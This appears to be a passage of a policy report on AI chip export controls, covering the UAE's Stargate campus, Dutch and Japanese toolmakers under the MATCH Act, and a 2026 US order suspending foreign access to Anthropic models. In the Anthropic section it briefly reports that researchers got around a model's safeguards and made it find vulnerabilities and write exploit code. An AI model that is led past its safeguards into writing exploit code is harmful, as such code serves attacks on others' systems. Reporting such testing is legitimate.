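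Leaving China did not bring the UAE unrestricted access to chips. It had lobbied for such access for years, but earlier US administrations feared that technology such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips could leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The two countries reached a deal on access in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The White House said the UAE would also build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and tighten its rules against diversion.

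The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that a trillion dollars was "already invested". That figure probably covers Emirati holdings of every kind, built up over many years, so it is a poor measure of how much the 2025 agreement has produced. Al Otaiba was clearer about strategy, saying "We are not hedging." In Chatham House's terms, this is an unusually complete form of alignment.

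### Five gigawatts on paper

Officials and newspapers often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE. The campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, which G42's subsidiary Khazna is building for a group that includes OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

| Part of the project | Planned power | Position in autumn 2026 |
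|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | On paper beyond the first gigawatt; layout under revision |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction |
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Nearly finished; due to open by the end of the year |

The first stage is 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. By August 2026, two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and Khazna expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still listed the 200 megawatts as expected capacity and described progress on the first phase as unclear. The public record therefore showed no operating capacity at that point, seventeen months after the campus was announced.

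The cost figures are confused in the same way. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports the minister's figure of more than $30 billion for all 5 gigawatts. The Straits Times gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. If The Straits Times is right, the full campus would cost around $150 billion at the same rate.

Electricity is the UAE's strongest bargaining asset. Developers in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, while Emirati state companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Even so, the campus is very large relative to the country's electricity use. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres took about 3. One gigawatt running all year needs 8.8 terawatt-hours, so the full five-gigawatt campus would need 44, about a quarter of current national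 consumption. Two projects under way, a solar plant with batteries due in 2027 and a gas plant meant for data centres, should each supply one gigawatt. The UAE would have to find the other three gigawatts elsewhere.

War has made these plans harder to carry out. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran's military named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the government was revising the campus, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground. Khazna denies any delay, and G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Dispersing the campus could protect its computing capacity, but each extra site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It could also make the capacity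 less useful for training, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

### How many chips, and for whom

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies building in the country. If electricity were split the same way, G42 would get 1 gigawatt of the full campus's power, or 40 megawatts of the first stage's.

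Emirati developers can get at most G42's fifth, and they will compete for it with foreign customers, because G42 intends to sell computing power abroad. Varghese reports in *New update on Stargate UAE* that G42 wants to link hubs in the UAE with Asia, Europe and Africa. Al Otaiba has said that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population.

Washington licensed far fewer chips than the draft provided for. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its annual share under the draft. CSIS converts that to roughly 135,000 H100s, nearly three times the basic cap that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country over three years. Microsoft said the same month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE and had licences for 60,400 more. Together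 these equal about 26,000 H100s.

Deliveries are much harder to count. Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that the "first batch" of advanced chips had arrived and that more were coming, but a batch could be a few racks or tens of thousands of processors. Licences have not been a good guide to deliveries since July 2026 either, because the main buyers no longer need them.

### The approved list

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into country group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The department cited Emirati support in the US war in Iran, during which the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted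 AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports an American official's view that this had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally.

The promotion did not free the chip trade. The rule's text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

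- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

Other companies can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. ADNOC, the state oil company, is not on the approved list. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in planning oil production. It can get computing power from approved companies, but it would need a licence or its own approval to buy the chips. Applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company, get favourable review, though Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that each transaction still needs a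 licence.

The November 2026 chip rule kept this arrangement. The July rule already required a licence for exports to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, although Holland & Knight describe the requirement as new. BIS probably had to restate these terms because it was repealing the worldwide licence requirement that the July rule relied on. Group A:5 countries are otherwise exempt from licences based on destination, so without its own clause the UAE could have bought chips as freely as Germany.

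The UAE's terms are stricter than Malaysia's in one respect. Malaysia's exemption covers any company with an American parent, while in the UAE an American company outside the eight has to apply.

The April deadline matters most to G42, the UAE's national AI champion. To keep its approval without reapplying, G42 must "become a U.S. company", which the rule does not define. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to do this by making American investors the majority owners, according to Hindustan Times.

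Saudi Arabia has made a similar deal on looser terms. Humain, the AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, received the same authorisation as G42 that November, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Saudi Arabia remains outside group A:5, so Humain has no standing exemption like G42's. But Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, for which the November 2026 rule presumes approval, and Humain has no deadline to become a US company. G42 has better access to chips until April. After that, which company has better access depends on what the US government accepts as a US company.

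### Falcon, Jais and K2

The UAE had begun building its own AI models before the 2025 agreement. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the open-weight model Falcon 180B, which it had trained from scratch on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 1/26 of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for a frontier model. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on chips from Cerebras, an American rival of Nvidia.

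The UAE also relied on Chinese work for one of its showpiece models, K2 Think, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2025. Its developers built it on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran it on Cerebras chips. Four months before the release, the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China. Using Qwen2.5 did not obviously break that agreement, because a downloaded model creates no continuing tie to its maker. The university has since built a second version on a base model that it trained itself.

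Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, says the country exports its models to states that cannot build their own. Their quality is less certain. K2 Think's developers claimed it matched much larger systems on mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that some test problems had appeared in its training data. In their own comparison, K2 Think did no better than other open models of similar size. That is a respectable result for a country of about eleven million people, but K2 Think would not replace the American models that Stargate UAE is meant to run.

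### The objection about China

American critics make two arguments against the deal. The first is that chips sent to the UAE, or the technology in them, will reach China. The country is a trading hub, and G42 had Chinese suppliers until recently. The Commerce Department replies that the UAE now enforces its own strategic trade controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there to monitor shipments. The approved list also helps because it specifies exactly who may receive chips, and approval does not override the controls on forbidden uses and users. The November rule also limits renting computing power to Chinese companies.

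These are reasonable safeguards against smuggling and rental, provided that inspectors can check who uses the machines. Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, offers a broader defence in Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), arguing that the United States has never managed to restrict technology and should court allies who might otherwise fall into China's sphere. This is a reason to sell the UAE some chips, but Washington would still have to decide how many to sell and how closely to watch them.

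The second argument is that large shipments could hurt the United States in the AI race even if none of the chips reach China, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American data centers. The Emirati pledge to finance equal capacity in the United States solves this problem only if money, rather than chips or grid connections, is what limits construction there.

The motive for the July rule is also disputed. Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whoever is right,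 the connection makes the rule an obvious target for a future administration.

### A place in the supply chain or a hosting contract

On an optimistic reading, the UAE has made itself useful enough to the United States to be safe from US restrictions. Hosting a significant part of the US AI industry gives it more protection than an ordinary customer has. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft are putting computers there because it can supply power quickly, and they would lobby hard against any measure that left those computers idle. The UAE is also a military partner and a large investor.

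But other countries can build power stations, so electricity is not a chokepoint like ASML's machines. The National suggests that rival hubs may be quicker to let technology companies buy clean power directly. The UAE leads in speed, but it could lose that lead while it disperses and fortifies its sites.

Washington cannot literally switch off the UAE's computing capacity, since an export rule cannot remove chips from a building, but it can refuse the next generation of chips, and a data centre without replacements falls behind within a few years. It also has some control over installed machines, because the November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies covers later changes in use, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens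 countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include a lower export-control status, which would undo the UAE's July promotion. American operators could also withdraw their models and staff.

The two readings apply to different parts of the campus. Cutting off all of it would hurt American companies, which helps protect the four-fifths that the 2025 draft set aside for them. Cutting off G42's fifth would do them little harm and might even free chips for them. The UAE's position is therefore more secure in hosting American companies than in securing computing power of its own. Chatham House advised putting the conditions for suspension in writing, but G42's written terms provide only an expiry date and an undefined test for continuing past it.

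## The Netherlands and Japan: suppliers of chipmaking machines

Unlike the UAE's electricity, the chipmaking machines made in the Netherlands and Japan are hard to get elsewhere. Washington therefore puts a different kind of pressure on these two countries, asking them to limit what their companies sell to China, one of those companies' largest markets. Since 2022 both governments have adopted many of the restrictions it wanted, though later and more narrowly. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would let the United States impose the rest.

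### What the machines do

Factories make chips by building up circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a film of metal or insulating material, and another machine adds a coating of light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. A chemical washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film beneath. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

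Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines for advanced work use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A factory without EUV can print a fine layer in several passes with an immersion machine, but this is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, relies on DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

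EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. ASML took around two decades to make this work reliably, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up during that time. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that developed the light source. A competitor would have to match these suppliers as well as ASML, and win over the few chipmakers that can afford such machines.

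Japan's strength is spread over more companies and products. Tokyo Electron makes around nine in ten of the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, including those that work alongside ASML's EUV machines. Lasertec is the only supplier of equipment that uses EUV light to check the plates carrying the circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron also sells many etching and deposition machines, but there it competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Chinese machines for those two steps are already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

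### How the two countries joined the controls

The American controls of October 2022 restricted what Applied Materials and Lam Research could sell to Chinese factories, but left much of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's business alone. The United States pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales too. The Dutch had blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, so the argument was mainly about DUV machines. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands would decide for itself, the South China Morning Post reported. She feared that if the European Union negotiated, DUV machines would be traded away in a wider deal.

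The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its text. Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs* describes the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences on 23 July 2023 for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's most advanced immersion machines. Neither rule named China. The Dutch regulation, which CSIS has translated, defines controlled machines by their technology or performance. Both governments could still approve individual sales.

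Washington went further in October 2023, claiming control over some older ASML machines because they contained American components. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* reports that three parties in the Dutch parliament wanted the government to defend ASML more strongly. According to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*, Schreinemacher then promised to take the matter to the EU, which she had earlier avoided doing.

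The Dutch government eventually resolved this by tightening its own export rules. In September 2024 it extended them to two of ASML's older models, and ASML could then apply for licences in the Netherlands instead of the United States. It added certain measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. The Dutch kept control of licensing by adopting rules close to the American restrictions, so Chinese buyers gained little from the change.

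### The foreign direct product rule and its exemptions

American export law can apply to a machine built in the Netherlands or Japan in two ways. First, it covers a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, normally 25% for China. Second, the foreign direct product rule can apply if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology or software.

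These limits once left Washington dependent on Dutch consent. During President Trump's first term, an EUV machine ordered by a Chinese customer fell below the content threshold. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary by amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo appealed to the Dutch prime minister instead. American officials shared an intelligence assessment, the Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

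In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to many kinds of chipmaking equipment. A foreign machine could now come under US export controls because it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost all chips are. But the department exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, though not from South Korea or Taiwan.

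Because of the exemption, ASML and Tokyo Electron, unlike American companies, may service their machines in advanced Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk, both keep engineers permanently at their customers' sites to calibrate the machines and replace parts.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would end that difference. Lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make allies adopt controls as strict as America's. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out how this would work:

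- The administration identifies important machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories it wants to restrict.
- It then asks the countries that make such machines to control them too, with a presumption that they will refuse licences.
- After 240 days, or up to 300 with an extension, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on equipment from any ally whose rules still fall short.

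To do this, the department could remove the exemptions, restrict the use of American components or claim control over foreign machines containing any controlled American content. The House text would spare existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, which matters to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The Senate version gives negotiations 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

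The bill would stop ASML from exporting any immersion DUV machines to China, whereas current rules restrict only some of them, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). The bill would also restrict supplies to five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House text would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates when it calls the resulting controls "almost immutable" on the grounds that a president could not reverse them alone.

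In early December the last of the congressional leaders who had to approve the bill agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports a late concession to toolmakers, who would need US permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. How much this helps them depends on how often Washington grants permission. The bill had not yet become law.

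### The response from The Hague and Tokyo

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country regulating Dutch exports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns but preferred "surgical" controls (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He said that the government judges each licence application on its merits under EU law, whereas the default under the bill is refusal.

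In June Sjoerdsma took these concerns to Congress, a step he called "exceptional" in an interview reported by The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen went further on a visit to Beijing in November, telling reporters that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing. The European Commission has also called for Congress to drop the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

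The Dutch government has lobbied hard without publicly threatening retaliation. When members of parliament asked whether European laws could protect companies from the bill, Minister Sjoerdsma replied that such protections existed but declined to speculate about using them (Sjoerdsma 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*).

Tokyo's position on the bill is less clear. The Dutch say they have discussed it with other countries but will not disclose details. In 2023, some Japanese policymakers and executives worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers (Park 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). Japan still has those commercial reasons to resist, but it is also in a dispute with China over Taiwan, which makes a public quarrel with the United States, its main military ally, less attractive.

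### Sales to China under the controls

ASML's sales to China grew rapidly after the first controls, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | Equipment | Hindustan Times |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment | Hindustan Times |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All net sales | Zhang |
| January–September 2026 | 19% | All revenue | Hindustan Times |

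The fall in China's share of ASML's sales after 2024 looks steeper than it was because the definition of the share changed. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the share for 2025 as 33%, probably because it leaves out servicing. By the lower of the two percentages for 2025, ASML still earned about €9.5 billion in China that year. Tokyo Electron took more than 40% of its revenue from China in the year to March 2024, and remains more dependent on China than ASML. Both companies may have lost some sales because of the 2023 rules, but their Chinese business still grew.

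The MATCH Act could cost ASML much more. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full servicing ban would reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the lost revenue would equal nearly three quarters of its Chinese business. The estimate may therefore include lost sales of new machines as well as lost servicing.

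The bill could also hurt manufacturers in other countries that buy chips for products outside the AI industry, even if it slowed no AI developer directly. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and needs DUV machines to expand production. Hindustan Times argues that a ban would tighten supplies of these chips and of older memory.

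### Chinese retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

China has answered foreign export controls by restricting its own exports of materials. In July 2023, days after the Dutch announced their DUV rule, Beijing said exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences. The timing suggests retaliation against the Netherlands, though the United States was probably a target too.

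A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, showed how quickly China could put pressure on Europe. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions, fearing that production and know-how would leave Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive soon afterwards. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its intervention that November.

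UA.News' *China calls on Netherlands to support supply chain stability* reports that a Dutch court in the Nexperia case allowed administrators to seek outside investors in November 2026 and that Wingtech intended to appeal. ABC Color's *China pide a La Haya un entorno "justo" para empresas chinas* (2026) reports that Wingtech has also rejected a proposal to split Nexperia and disclosed that its Dutch subsidiary is claiming $2 billion from it. The dispute was about ownership rather than ASML's exports, but it shows that a country can use cheap chips as well as rare machines to apply pressure.

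Japan has faced similar pressure over Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* links the deposits to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan, so they should not count as a consequence of Japan's controls on chipmaking machines.

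China might respond more directly to the MATCH Act. A Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them, and Beijing has announced a list of organisations that help to enforce such laws. ASML could face American penalties if it serviced a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties if it refused.

### China's own machines

The controls have given Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls probably caused some of this shift, but Beijing was already subsidising these companies, and the estimate does not separate the two causes.

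China's progress is slower in lithography. The Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that China has no immersion machine suitable for volume production and that nobody has confirmed that its most advanced candidate is used in a factory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. A year earlier, ASML's chief executive had said that China was 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking. China may therefore replace many Japanese etching and deposition machines before it can do without ASML.

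### Whether the machines give leverage

Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly as a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. How much leverage it gives the Dutch depends partly on whether they are bargaining with China or the United States.

Refusing to sell new machines to China would take years to have its full effect. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, and IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. Refusing to service the machines already there would work sooner. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year, while IO+ says the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

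These estimates may be too pessimistic for China. Most of the engineers who service the machines there are Chinese, as ChinaTalk points out, and could work for someone else. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements for some of the light sources. A lithography specialist writing under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company, could hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart to learn from them. Replacing every part would be harder, so output would probably fall but not stop. Even under the faster estimate, the effects would take longer to appear than in the Nexperia dispute, when carmakers felt the shortage within weeks.

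Threatening the United States would be more difficult. The Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying or servicing factories in the United States, but Nvidia's processors come mainly from Taiwan and use South Korean memory. The Dutch would have to cut off Taiwanese and South Korean companies too to do serious damage to American AI. If ASML only stopped supplying new machines, existing factories would keep producing for a time, and the ban would mostly affect later expansion. A ban on servicing could start to do damage within months, but ASML would lose most of its customers.

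Japan has the same problem. Tokyo Electron's coating machines would be hard to replace, but withholding them would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea as much as it would hurt the United States.

Dependence on American parts further weakens the threat. ASML needs Cymer's light sources, and Japanese toolmakers also use important American components. The House version of the MATCH Act would let Washington restrict those components directly. Cutting them off completely would hurt American chipmakers too, but Washington can make a smaller demand, that ASML give up its Chinese business, which is worth about a fifth of its revenue. A serious Dutch counter-threat would put much of the rest at risk.

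This is probably the main reason neither government has used its machines as leverage against Washington. Both also depend on the United States for defence and share some of its concerns about China, so neither has much reason to risk that relationship to protect sales it already restricts.

The two countries have had more success by delaying cooperation and negotiating its terms. Their companies kept selling DUV machines for most of a year after the American controls of 2022 and kept servicing machines for much longer. They also received exemptions from the foreign direct product rule. Those exemptions may also have been a reward for adopting controls, so they do not prove that Washington feared losing access to the machines.

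### Whether Washington needs their consent

Park argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, and that it should offset the costs it imposes on them. If an American company stops selling China a machine that a Japanese company will still supply, China may lose little while the American company loses a customer.

*H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), by the American advocacy group FDD Action, supports compelling allies to cooperate. If they do not do so voluntarily, the Commerce Department can extend its authority to machines built with American technology. Amuse on X opposes the bill but agrees that Washington already has much of this power. It wants Trump to remain free to negotiate how to use that power.

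The case for compulsion is strong for ASML and Tokyo Electron, because neither could easily build its machines without American suppliers. It is weaker for the smaller companies that repair the machines or sell spare parts, because Washington would find it hard to monitor a subcontractor inside a Chinese factory without help from the companies and governments that know the trade. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce little beyond the minimum. Repeated compulsion would also give foreign toolmakers a reason to replace American components, although developing an alternative to Cymer's EUV light source would take many years.

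Both versions of the MATCH Act begin with negotiations, so Congress appears to accept that willing allies are useful. The Netherlands and Japan could use the negotiating period to write their own rules and keep control of licensing, as the Dutch did in 2024. They would still have less freedom than before, because the House text requires Washington to restore its controls within 60 days if it decides an ally has become too lenient.

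## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines take months or years to affect the AI that people use, but a restriction on a model can take effect the same day. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

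### Who had Mythos before June

Anthropic was already limiting access before the government intervened. In early April it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company did not release the model to the general public because criminals could use the same skill to break into computer systems.

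In mid-April Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access to its Mythos model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until June. On 2 June Anthropic extended its Mythos access programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

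Anthropic did not name the new partners. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among their countries. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, so some may not have had access by 12 June. On 16 June, Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had access to Mythos. Either the plan for British banks had been delayed or Reuters meant banks in the European Union.

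On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government's order covered these two models but not Mythos Preview, so a foreign organisation that already had the older model could keep using it.

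### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would stay available.

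Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter.

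*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies the disagreement behind these claims. A government can restrict a model because it adds a new danger, or because it has a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. The second is easier to administer, since officials need not know what every other model can do. But it would cover almost any frontier model, so foreign customers' access would be much less secure.

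### Remote use as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government did not publish the letter, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg did on 16 June. Some accounts call the letter an executive order, perhaps because President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days earlier. That order set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies and did not bar anyone from using a model.

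The letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreign person, so a hospital in Toronto faced the same restrictions as a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

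Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. A user abroad who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and cloud companies relied on that advice. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only the transfer of model weights.

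For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the idea of a "deemed export". The law can treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a model's answer releases the technology behind it. The government might reply that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

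This is a good argument against the deemed-export theory, but the government may have other arguments. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something the rules already cover. The government did not make that argument in its June letter, which named the two models but did not specify any dangerous outputs.

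On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and to restore the company's access while the case ran, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under several statutes, including the main export-control law. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion much of what it wanted. No court appears to have ruled on the case by December, so the government's power to issue such an order remains untested.

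### The appeal at Evian

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 16 June, delegates discussed an exemption for "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that these partners could be either countries or companies, so the idea was still vague.

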